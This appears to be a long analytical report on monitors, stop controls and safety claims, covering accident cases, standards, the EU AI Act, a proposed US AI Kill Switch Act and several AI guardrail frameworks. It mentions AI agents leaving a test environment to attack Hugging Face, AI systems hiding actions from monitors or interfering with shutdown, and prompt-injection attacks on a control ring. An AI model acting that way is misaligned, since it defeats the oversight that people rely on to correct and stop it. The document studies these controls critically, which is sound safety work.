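All four organisations could have obtained good results from testing individual parts. Tests would have revealed more if they had covered the whole protection process, from the first sign of a hazard to the final effect, or varied conditions that the original tests held constant.

| Case | A test that could have gone well | A test that could have exposed the fault |
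|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | Send the filter a single spike or a lasting error | Send pairs of spikes at varying intervals |
| Tempe | Check whether the sensors detect a pedestrian | Measure the time from detection to full braking with the settings used on public roads, and how often operators look away |
| Knight Capital | Check that each existing control functions as intended | Exceed a position limit in a simulated market and see whether orders stop |
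| Hugging Face | Check whether the tool raises an alert | Run drills that measure the time from alert to complete stop, and count the tests with no monitor |

Most of these tests would have taken little effort compared with the harm. One simulated breach, for example, would have shown Knight that its limit didn't block anything. Liao's markers tested language model monitors in the same way.

The fault in the Qantas filter was harder to anticipate, because testers would have had to think of using pairs of spikes, but it was not necessarily hard to trigger. If they had fed the filter pairs of half-second spikes, with the second starting at a random moment in the ten seconds after the start of the first, the second would have been present at the end of the 1.2-second period in about 5% of cases. Sixty pairs would have had a 95% chance of including at least one such case. The ATSB notes that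 several features could have prevented the accident, such as a check that readings were within a plausible range, but that designers also have to avoid needless complexity and need a reason to add each feature.

Better measurement would have helped less with some of the other weaknesses. Drills can show that staff are slow to stop a run, but they can't ensure that staff will recognise an unfamiliar kind of danger as a reason to stop. Operators may also behave differently when they know someone is recording their attention.

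### From one accident to a failure rate

An accident investigation can establish that a particular path from a fault to harm exists, and it often reveals a weakness that nobody had thought to test. It can't establish how often monitors succeed, because investigators examine cases where protection failed. A filter that lets through half of all faults and one that lets through one in a thousand could lead to identical accident reports. Even on Flight 72, the filter rejected almost all of the false readings.

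The ATSB could estimate a rate only because it also knew how many hours the aircraft had flown without such an accident. Judging OpenAI's decision on 27 June fairly would likewise require knowing how often staff had received similar alerts and correctly dismissed them. If they had done so hundreds of times, the decision was an understandable mistake and the tool needed fewer false alarms. If such alerts were rare, the decision is much harder to excuse.

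Investigations also can't usually divide responsibility between causes. The ATSB counts a factor as contributing to an accident if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have been less severe. Several factors can meet that test at once. In Tempe, earlier recognition, emergency braking or an attentive operator might each have saved Herzberg's life, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the crash was due to each. An engineer deciding which of the three to improve in other cars would need to know how often each one fails.

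A report's purpose also affects its evidence. The ATSB doesn't assign blame, while the SEC was establishing rule violations and OpenAI was describing its own failures. OpenAI's dates are specific enough to check against Hugging Face's records, but its estimates of what its new monitors would have caught are harder for outsiders to verify.

Repairs after an accident may prevent only the sequence of events that investigators found. Airbus redesigned its filter, and the ATSB concluded that the same type of accident would not happen again. That conclusion is well supported, but it concerns one sequence of false readings. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks used leftover test data in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a check of test data to a list, but it didn't ask whether it could block erroneous orders from its other systems.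 Ten months later, the old function on the eighth server began sending such orders.

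## What standards, laws and published frameworks claim and disclaim

Knight Capital's staff checked that its existing controls worked and concluded that the firm complied with the market access rule. That conclusion follows only if the rule requires working controls and nothing more. Some standards and laws on monitors and stop controls require a control that works, some require a system whose risk is acceptable, and some require both.

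### What "safe" means in a standard

The 2014 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. The same robot with the same accident rate could therefore count as safe in one country and unsafe in another.

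The Guide's 1999 edition also states that there is no absolute safety, because some residual risk always remains, and the 2014 edition treats some risk as inherent in every product. Both editions advise against using "safe" and "safety" descriptively when the words add no information, since readers may take them as a promise that there is no risk. They recommend naming the purpose instead, as in "protective helmet" for "safety helmet". On this advice, a "safety monitor" might become a "reactor temperature limiter", a name that makes clear the device does not protect against other hazards, such as a leaking flange.

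The machinery safety standard ISO 12100 requires designers to remove hazards through the design itself before adding guards and protective devices, and to rely on warnings last. ISO 13850 classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure and forbids designers to use it as a substitute for other safeguards, so a machine whose only protection was an emergency stop would not comply, however quickly it stopped.

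### Integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment, grades protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how rarely they fail dangerously. For a function that is needed no more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range of average probability of failure on demand. For functions that act more often or continuously, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates per hour.

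| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean trials needed to support the band's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | About 30,000 |

The last column applies the rule of three, at 95% confidence, to the figures for failure on demand. It is not part of the standard.

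Engineers choose the level by working backwards from a tolerable accident rate. Suppose the pressure in a tank would rise dangerously once in 10 years, and the operator will tolerate one rupture in 5,000 years. The trip function may then fail on one demand in 500, a pfd of 2 × 10⁻³, which falls in SIL 2. If the operator later runs the plant harder and the pressure rises dangerously once a year, the tank will rupture once in 500 years on average, ten times the rate the operator agreed to, even though the trip function still meets SIL 2.

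A SIL therefore applies to a particular function under the assumptions used to set its target, so an advertisement for a "SIL 3 controller" leaves most of the safety question unanswered. The bands also cover only dangerous failures, so a function that trips needlessly every week can still qualify. Engineers calculate the figures mainly from random hardware failures. For design and software mistakes, IEC 61508 prescribes development methods that become stricter with each level. A SIL 3 label on software usually means that its developers followed demanding methods, and seldom that anyone has observed its failure rate.

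### Standards for monitors and the arguments around them

ASTM F3269 applies runtime assurance to aircraft. It focuses assurance on the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions, which are the trusted backups, because engineers can't certify the complex function in the usual way. Engineers who follow the practice still have to decide which behaviours are hazardous and show that the recovery function can handle them. The proofs for trusted backups assume that both have been done correctly, and following the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

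Many accidents happen even though every component works as designed, and ISO 21448 covers this problem for road vehicles. Its stated goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, meaning shortcomings in what a system can do or in how its designers specified it. Uber's software, which made no allowance for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, would be a clear example. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can test the known hazardous scenarios one by one, but they also have to argue that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low, using evidence such as driving in representative conditions and monitoring vehicles after release. A monitor that never malfunctions can still fail under ISO 21448, either because it can't recognise a hazard or because it brakes when there is none.

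UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists topics the argument must address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe an architecture or a maximum accident rate. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim in the argument still holds. If a safety case relies on a camera detecting 99% of pedestrians in rain and the cars in service detect 96%, the argument has failed, even if nobody has been hurt. Of these standards, UL 4600 comes closest to requiring a safe system, but it does so only by requiring a safety argument that assessors find convincing.

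### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control access to essential services. Article 9, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers the whole system and requires the supplier to reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". Like Guide 51, the Act sets no numerical limit. It makes sense to assess hazards both separately and together, because ten risks that are each tolerable may be intolerable in combination.

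The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the Act's requirements for human control of high-risk systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. These requirements cover two of the problems in the Tempe crash, the overseer's attention and the system's condition after a stop, but they all apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

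A safe state can be harder to define for office software than for a machine. Suppose an employer stops a program that screens job applications because it has been rejecting qualified people. The program halts at once, but the rejection letters have already gone out, and nobody is reviewing the remaining applications. An engineer could measure how quickly the program halted, but whether the halt leaves applicants in an acceptable position depends on the employer having staff to take over and a way to reopen rejected applications.

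The Act also does not specify how to test these abilities. European standards bodies were still developing standards for such testing in April 2025, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

Neither duty applies yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and migration, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products already covered by EU product safety law, the date is 2 August 2028.

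### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

A bill in the US House of Representatives concentrates on the stop control. Under the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would have to require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop a model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk;
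- shut the system down.

The bill covers AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million, but only if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. These incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Hiding from a monitor would therefore count even if no harm followed. After an incident, the department could order a response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, and the department would verify that it had. The department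 could fine a company up to $2 million for each day of a violation and up to $20 million for each day that it ignored an emergency order.

These duties mostly concern whether the control works when invoked, which is the most modest claim a test can support. The bill doesn't require a company to run a monitor that would notice an incident. It sets no maximum stopping time, and the department's standards for shutdown would be voluntary. The audits it describes take place after an emergency order, so a company might not discover that its switch is inadequate until it needs it. The department would at least have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require a gradual response, such as slowing the system or moving work to a backup. A company can't shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded and run themselves.

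Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the bill with Representative Nathaniel Moran, presents its narrow scope as an advantage. He says it would not dictate how companies build AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January.

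Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether the bill would have covered that attack. The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast notes that the attack began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The red-teaming exclusion might not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could rely on that phrase instead.

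A law that required a safe system would look more like the proposal in *Affirmative safety* (2024), under which developers would have to show regulators that each type of risk is below a set threshold. One illustrative threshold is 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control. The paper gives no period for this figure, but it needs one, because a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year could reach about 1 in 2,000 over 50 years. Even with a period, good results from a kill switch would be only a small part of the evidence, because the threshold covers loss of control from any cause.

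### Seven frameworks and their stated limits

Developers of monitoring frameworks also have to choose between claiming that a control works and claiming that a system is safe. Seven frameworks from 2025 and 2026 illustrate how developers describe their results, but these examples can't show how common disclaimers are across the field.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) presents Antahkarana, a program for running AI agents in which every action has to pass a central check. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a stop protocol that combines a monitor, a gate, a controller for reaching a safe state, and human approval before a restart. Other published frameworks include *AI Sandboxes*, by Singh and colleagues, and the "assurance stack" from the research agenda by Zheng and colleagues.

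The other three appear in Brown's article *Runtime Guardrails Are Only as Good as They Are Effective* (2026). Proof-of-Guardrail, from Sahara Labs AI, uses a sealed part of a processor to sign a statement that a particular guardrail (a filter on an AI system's behaviour) ran. Attestable Audits, from researchers at Cambridge and Nokia Bell Labs, does the same for safety benchmarks. A2AS, from a group of companies that includes AWS, Google and Meta, puts rules for an agent in the text that the agent's model reads. Brown runs a firm that tests AI systems independently, and so has a commercial interest in the article's conclusion that guardrails need such testing.

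| Framework | Proved | Measured | Disclaimed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antahkarana, by Soni | No action bypasses the check in any of the 291 states of a small model | 432 of 432 attacks blocked | A proof for models of any size, for the learned risk scorer or for future releases | The model is small and leaves out the learned parts |
| AI Sandboxes, by Singh and colleagues | No property of a particular system | Nothing new; four worked examples | Claims about conditions outside the test | Every test environment has a boundary |
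| Proof-of-Guardrail | A particular guardrail ran | Nothing in Brown's account | That the guardrail decides correctly | Guardrails make errors, and attackers can get round them |
| Attestable Audits | A benchmark ran and gave the stated result | The benchmark score | Reliability in real use, a limit that Brown adds | A benchmark doesn't cover the whole operating domain |
| A2AS | Nothing in Brown's account | Nothing in Brown's account | Protection when rules are badly written or the model misreads them | The model itself has to interpret the rules |
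| Safe-stop protocol, by Ahn | Nothing | Nothing | Formal proof, a tested speed and evidence of operational safety | Ahn proposes a design and has not built it |
| Assurance stack, by Zheng and colleagues | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | That a model's good test results make the whole system safe | Information and assumptions can get lost between components |

The word "proof" has two meanings in the table. Soni's proof covers every state of a model, while Proof-of-Guardrail gives a customer cryptographic evidence that a guardrail was running. Such evidence would have been useful in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI's monitors weren't running on the tests. But the evidence is the same whether the guardrail misses 1% of violations or 80%. Brown likewise distinguishes between having any guardrail in place, which is a fact about a system's architecture, and showing that it works, which takes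 evidence about its performance.

### A framework that claims a guarantee

Antahkarana makes the strongest claims of the seven. Soni states the result of one of its release tests as "injected instructions never cause a real action". The paper also asserts that an attacker can make the AI model suggest anything but can't make it take any action.

These claims rest on single-use tokens. A component called the control ring evaluates each proposed action based on its type and a risk score. If the ring allows the action, it issues a token that is valid once, for that action only. The parts of the system that carry out actions reject any action without a matching token. This is a sound design that applies complete mediation, the principle that every action must be checked before it is carried out.

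Soni modelled the coordination logic as a small system with 291 reachable states, and a program checked every one. No action went ahead without a token, no token worked twice, and no agent acted after a supervisor had stopped it. Soni also built three faulty versions of the model, each with one of these protections removed. The checker found the error in all three and returned the shortest sequence of steps leading to it, which was four steps for an action that bypassed the ring. This test is valuable because a checker that can't detect errors would also report none. The paper counts six rules in its core, but it reports the exhaustive check and the faulty versions for only these three.

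The proof doesn't support the claim about injected instructions. Suppose a malicious email tells an assistant to forward a contract to an outsider, and the risk scorer wrongly rates the forwarding as routine. The ring allows it, issues a valid token, and the contract goes out. No action has bypassed the ring, so the proof still holds. Whether the ring refuses harmful actions depends on the scorer, which Soni states is outside the model.

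The evidence about injected instructions therefore comes from the test, in which Antahkarana blocked all 432 attacks on an AI model with 7 billion parameters. If those attacks were an independent and representative sample, then by the rule of three the result would still be consistent with similar attacks succeeding up to about 0.7% of the time. The test set had 500 cases, and the paper doesn't report how many of the other 68 Antahkarana blocked. That matters because a system that refused everything would also have blocked all 432 attacks.

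Soni's limitations section is much more careful than the claim in the results. There, Soni describes the proof as finite, separates what a program checked from what was measured, and acknowledges that all the figures come from the framework's own tests. A reader who stopped at the results would mistake a bounded proof and one favourable experiment for a guarantee.

Not every guarantee is an overclaim. Wan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that a machine breaks its rule, whatever its planner proposes. The limit includes a term for the chance that the certificate is wrong, so anyone who relies on the guarantee has to give a figure for that chance.

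### Which reasons would survive unlimited time and money

Builders give several kinds of reasons for their disclaimers. One way to sort them is to ask which limitations would remain if a team had unlimited time, money and legal protection. Those limitations come from theory or statistics, and the rest reflect the team's resources or choices.

Any team's proof would still cover a model and not the machine, but how closely the two match depends on the team's effort. Soni plans to replace the check of 291 states with a proof that has no size limit, and already replays records of the program's behaviour through the model to see whether they agree. The paper reports that the model accepted a million artificial records of permitted behaviour, which mainly shows that it doesn't reject things it should accept. The paper describes only one artificial record of a bypass, which the model correctly rejected.

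A rule may also fail to cover a hazard, and more spending can't fully prevent this, because the proof leaves out hazards nobody has thought of. ISO 21448 reflects this limit by requiring developers to argue about unknown scenarios. In an experiment, the database guard blocked every unsafe action its conditions covered but allowed all five kinds they didn't cover.

No finite number of successful tests can bring the statistical upper limit on a failure rate to zero, but a team can lower it by running more tests. Soni's 432 trials without a failure put the limit at 0.7%, and ten times as many would have put it at 0.07%. It is correct to write that "testing can't prove safety", but more useful to give the limit as well.

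Designers can avoid some of the limitations that change causes, but not all of them. Nobody can test a monitor today against next year's attacks or weather. But designers can make a guarantee that survives particular changes, and they can repeat their tests whenever something changes. The proofs for trusted backups, for example, still hold after the main controller is retrained. Soni repeated the checks at each of six further releases and found that the core rules still held. The paper describes this as evidence about those releases, since nobody has proved that a later version can't break the rules. When a team doesn't retest a new version, the limitation results from its decision to save effort.

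Other limitations would disappear with enough resources. Soni's results are self-graded because no outsider had finished testing the system, and the paper describes plans for an open challenge to attackers. Ahn has no measurements because the protocol exists only as a design. These limitations reflect unfinished work, so they aren't evidence that better results are impossible.

Liability and reviewers' expectations probably encourage disclaimers, though none of the seven frameworks gives either as a reason. A company that calls its product safe may have to defend the word in court after an accident, and researchers expect a paper to have a section on limitations. Given these incentives, and because a cautious sentence takes almost no effort to add, a disclaimer can be true but still reveal little about how carefully the builders examined their system. Commercial pressure also discourages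 disclaimers, since a guarantee attracts more attention than a bounded result. Brown observes that companies commonly use the word "assurance" to market guardrails that judge an agent's behaviour, although a guardrail's presence doesn't show that it works.

### Disclaimers that somebody can check

ASTM's standards include a stock sentence stating that the document "does not purport to address all of the safety concerns" associated with its use. The same words appear in standards for concrete, paint and aircraft software. The sentence is true of all of them, so an engineer can't learn anything from it about a particular monitor. It would remain true whatever engineers observed or repaired.

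A useful disclaimer names a condition that somebody can check. The warehouse truck's stopping distance was valid only if its brakes slowed it by at least 1.43 m/s². A supervisor can measure the braking each morning and keep the truck parked if the figure is lower. The disclaimer "Performance may vary with floor conditions" refers to the same weakness but gives the supervisor no threshold to check.

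The frameworks' disclaimers vary in how useful they are to an operator. Soni states that the proof leaves out the risk scorer, so an operator knows to test that component separately. The warning in A2AS that poorly written policies "create false security" is less helpful because it doesn't explain how to recognise a poor policy before it fails. Ahn's disclaimers are specific about the missing evidence: no implementation, no data and no verified response time. Ahn also rules out relying on evidence from similar designs, such as the proofs for Simplex, so the new protocol needs a proof or experiment of its own.

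Singh and colleagues make such conditions part of the record of every test. In one example, a robot arm on a test stand handles objects while a monitor measures its grip force, and a relay activates if the force is too high. The record lists what the test left out, such as contact with people and certain combinations of delays. It must also include the gripper's calibration, because without it a complete record of forces can't support a claim about safe contact. A factory manager could see from the list that the test doesn't cover using the arm beside people.

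Software can check some conditions while the system runs. Zheng and colleagues propose that each learned component should have its assumptions specified, such as the quality of the sensor images or the maximum delay. If an assumption fails, the component should report its output as unknown so the monitor can switch to the backup. The safety performance indicators in UL 4600 serve a similar purpose over months of service. Both approaches turn limitations that might only have been documented into checks that trigger a response. These checks cover only conditions that someone has named and a sensor can measure, so they can't replace the broader warning about unknown hazards.

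The same approach can turn Soni's overclaim into a supportable one. The original is "injected instructions never cause a real action". A version that fits the evidence would be:

In a test with one 7-billion-parameter model, the control ring blocked all 432 injection attacks. If future attacks resemble these and are independent, fewer than 0.7% should succeed, with 95% confidence. This figure does not apply to attackers who adapt to the ring, and it holds only if every tool rejects actions without a token. Any change to the model, the risk scorer or the set of tools requires a new test.

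The new version is longer and less impressive, but it is more useful to an operator because its parts can be checked. Someone can send each tool an action without a token to see whether the tool refuses, look in the release notes for changes to the model or scorer, and have a security team try attacks designed around the ring. If a check fails, the operator knows which part of the claim to stop relying on.

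## How engineers, regulators and critics have received such claims

Some critics object that claims about verified and monitored systems go beyond what any proof or test could show. Others worry that cautious wording makes weak evidence look respectable. The first objection started an angry dispute among computer scientists in 1988, and a case that raised the same question led to legal action within three years.

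### Can anyone prove that a running program is correct?

In *Program Verification*, an article published in *Communications of the ACM* in September 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody can prove that a program will behave correctly when a physical machine runs it.

The argument depends on a distinction between absolute and relative verification. Absolute verification deduces a conclusion from definitions, which makes it conclusive, but it applies only to abstract objects such as algorithms. A computer is a physical system, and only experience can show what it will do. Relative verification can deal with physical systems, but it is never conclusive because it depends on premises about how the parts behave. For example, a proof can show that a program will print 4 if the chip's adder works, but it cannot show that the adder will work tomorrow.

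Ten computer scientists responded the following March in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that Fetzer had attacked a position nobody held. They argued that researchers had carefully described the limits of verification in many technical papers, almost none of which Fetzer cited, and that his reasoning would count equally against most of theoretical computer science, which also studies programs without running them.

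Fetzer replied that two of the field's leading figures, Hoare and Dijkstra, had described certainty as the goal. He conceded that one of his statements, about programs in assembly language, might be literally false. He denied having called verification useless, and said he objected to pursuing it in the belief that it could guarantee a program's performance. In an online exchange, he said he had always accepted that program verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics.

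The safety researcher Peter Ladkin still thinks there is a very short refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. He explains in *Fetzer* (2019) that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is true whatever happens, one step of logic proves that the program meets it. This counters the impossibility claim, but a specification that allows everything does not protect a passenger. A useful specification has to exclude some behaviour of the machine, and then Fetzer's question about the silicon still has to be answered.

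The two sides disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggests. Both recommended work by Avra Cohn of Cambridge University. Ardis and colleagues listed her report on a microprocessor called VIPER as a current technical reference, and Fetzer praised her forthcoming article, *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (Cohn, 1989), although she and two Cambridge colleagues had rejected his analysis. The two sides disputed whether anyone really claimed to have proved something about a physical device, and somebody had made such a claim about VIPER.

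### What the VIPER proof covered

Three engineers at a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), designed VIPER for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. They kept it simple enough to reason about mathematically and made it halt when it detected an error, such as an illegal instruction or a memory that failed to respond in time.

A 1988 advertisement called VIPER the first microprocessor on the market with a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". Brock and Hunt reviewed the evidence for NASA and concluded in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991) that nobody had formally verified the chip.

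The designers had described VIPER at four levels of detail. The top level specified what each instruction should do. The "major-state machine" broke each instruction into steps, the block model showed the main components and their connections, and the last level showed the logic gates. The claim of proof required proofs linking each level to the next, from the top level down to the gates.

| Link | Evidence | What was missing |
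|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state machine | A machine-checked proof of over a million steps | Any check of the arithmetic, which both levels represented by the same unexamined expression |
| Top level to block model | A partial proof of over 7 million steps | The final comparison of the results with the specification |
| Block model to gates | Simulation with over 6,000 input patterns | A proof that the patterns covered every case, and a check of the whole arithmetic unit |
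| Gates to chip | Tests, and prototypes from two manufacturers | Nothing that a proof could supply |

Cohn produced the first two pieces of evidence. MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that one of the designers had already proved the first link by hand in three weeks. Cohn's machine-checked proof took six months and exposed errors in the model that the hand proof had missed. For instance, when the modelled processor fetched an instruction, it checked whether the previous one was legal.

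The real chips did not have these errors, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different design documents. This weakens the corrected proof as evidence about the chips. If the chips didn't share the model's errors, there is no reason to assume that correcting the model shows much about them.

Cohn also reports that in her first attempt to translate the block diagram into logic, she swapped the names of two lines. The proof system accepted the translation and produced plausible results. She discovered the mistake late, during an unsystematic inspection. Every step of a machine-checked proof may be valid even when the proof describes the wrong circuit.

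For a safety-critical chip, the most serious omission from VIPER's top-level specification was its stop control. The specification did not cover an operator resetting the chip, or the chip halting because its memory had failed to respond, so Cohn had to assume that neither happened. Even a complete proof would therefore not have shown that VIPER stopped properly, one of the features meant to make it safe.

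### How the lawsuit ended

Cohn delivered her critical report to RSRE in May 1988. Charter Technologies, a small English company with a licence to sell VIPER technology, said it did not see her findings until mid-1989. VIPER's first commercial user, an Australian company building a railway signalling and crossing system, then threatened legal action too. *Computer Weekly* reported the threat in a July 1990 article, which Windley (1990) forwarded in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. The ministry told the magazine that the dispute was a matter of interpretation and that nothing could be described as "absolutely fail safe".

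That reply is true of every chip ever made. The Australian company needed to know which links in the chain somebody had proved, and the ministry's statement did not help with that.

In January 1991 Charter took the ministry to the High Court, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested this vigorously, but Charter went into liquidation before the case could be heard, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof. Cohn, Brock and Hunt required a fully formal proof. MacKenzie notes that others would counter that most of mathematics has never been proved in that sense, and that the standard is too strict.

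The advertisement would have been misleading even by the looser standard of ordinary mathematics. Mathematicians leave out steps they believe they could fill in, but nobody had established that the 6,000 patterns covered every case. In his foreword to Brock and Hunt's report, John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, conceded that strict mathematics did not justify claiming a proof of any physical device. He remained confident in the chip because of careful argument, simulation and tests.

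Nobody had found a fault in the VIPER chips. The case was about how the evidence had been described. Charter's losses also had other causes. Many potential users found the chip too slow and too simple, or preferred microprocessors they already knew, and only one defence project had adopted it by the time of the lawsuit.

British officials remained interested in proof. In 1986 a government advisory council had suggested that mathematical proof should eventually be mandatory for any system whose failure could kill more than ten people. In April 1991, three months after Charter sued, the ministry issued a standard that favoured fully formal proof for the most critical software, though it allowed exceptions. This was a reasonable response to the affair, because Cohn had found real errors by insisting on formal proof, and she objected to people using the word "verified" without mentioning the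 level of the model or the assumptions.

### When a safety argument becomes paperwork

A document with more modest claims can also mislead its readers. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the most important dangers.

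Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as paperwork to complete. When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Many of the open hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work.

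Such an entry correctly records that the analysis is unfinished, but nobody can act on it because it does not identify what might catch fire or who should look. An honest list of open hazards could still have saved the aircraft if somebody had refused to accept the safety case until the list was shorter, but neither the reviewers nor the customer did so.

Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, thinks the problem extends beyond poor work on one aircraft. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. She would have them look for ways the system could cause harm. She also points out that there is little evidence comparing the effectiveness of safety cases with that of other forms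 of regulation.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that a good one includes a search for hazards, and that the Nimrod's was a bad one. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to use, but did not recommend abandoning them. Still, Leveson's objection applies even to a safety case that follows all the rules, because an engineer who has to defend a conclusion has little reason to look for the hazard that would overturn it.

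Rae and Alexander describe a related problem in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017). They use "probative blindness" for safety activities that raise people's confidence more than the information they provide can justify. An activity cannot warn of danger if it would have had the same result on a dangerous system. Knight Capital's review of its trading controls largely had this weakness, since checking the existing controls could not reveal that a necessary one was missing. Soni's test with a million records of permitted behaviour has the same weakness.

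Engineers can easily check evidence about a monitor by disconnecting the monitor or planting a known fault, then repeating the test. If the result doesn't change, the test could not have found the problem.

### Giving up the number

In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) advises companies to stop making claims they cannot demonstrate. His advice is for companies that have to show dangerous failure rates as low as one in a billion hours. Testing cannot support such rates, and Ladkin argues that no other method can either. Some organisations set a target and try to show they have met it, but he says critics always find mistakes in their arguments. Others follow a strict development process, but nobody has demonstrated a reliable link between following one and the quality of the product. He considers mathematical methods sound, and they eliminate whole classes of errors, but they do not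 produce a failure rate.

Ladkin supports the advice with figures for delivered software. Good practice at the time left less than one defect per 1,000 lines of code. The lowest rate he gives is one defect in 25,000 lines, for a smart card project of about 100,000 lines, though he says the same company had since done as well or better. Many defects also cause failures too rarely for any test to find. In IBM's records of design errors that customers reported between 1975 and 1980, a third of the reports concerned faults expected to cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation.

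Rushby agrees that counting failures can't provide enough confidence, but draws a different conclusion in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, a set of slides on aircraft and cars that use machine learning. He thinks assessors can make a useful claim about whether software contains any faults at all. Suppose p is the chance that it has none, and q is its chance of failing in an hour if it does have some. The chance of surviving n hours is then

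p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ.

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. If an assessor is 90% sure that the software is free of faults, the software has at least a 90% chance of surviving a billion hours. If the only evidence were 100,000 clean hours of testing, that chance would be about 1 in 10,000, on the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for clean records.

A 90% chance that software has no faults isn't enough for a regulator who approves ten types of aircraft, since one of them can be expected to have a fault. Rushby therefore combines the assessor's confidence with operating experience. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about faulty software, predicting operation without failure requires a failure-free record about a tenth as long as the total period the prediction covers. Flight tests can support a prediction for the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. Experience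 from those months can then support a prediction for the next six, and the operator can ground the fleet if a fault appears.

The disagreement with Ladkin is about whether anyone can justify a figure like 90%, and Ladkin's own defect rates suggest that this depends on the size of the program. If defects fell at random at the lowest rate he gives, a program of 100,000 lines would have a 2% chance of containing none, while a monitor of 1,000 lines would have a 96% chance. The monitor's 4% chance of a fault is still higher than the 1% or less that Littlewood and Rushby thought credible for a simple channel. Defects don't really fall at random, and the rates count only those that somebody found. Even so, Ladkin's advice looks right for large programs, while a small monitor that engineers have checked very carefully might justify the kind of claim Rushby wants.

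### Recording the doubts

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby propose a remedy for the bias that worries Leveson. Their method requires engineers to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the safety argument. Engineers must record each defeater and either answer it or accept it as a residual doubt. They must then assess the risk from the remaining doubts and decide whether it is tolerable.

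The claim might be that the warehouse truck stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle. "The floor may be wet" is a defeater. A supervisor can partly answer it by measuring the braking each morning, but somebody could spill water at noon, which leaves a residual doubt. The company might accept that doubt if spills are rare and the truck moves slowly, but it should not do so merely because somebody has written the doubt down.

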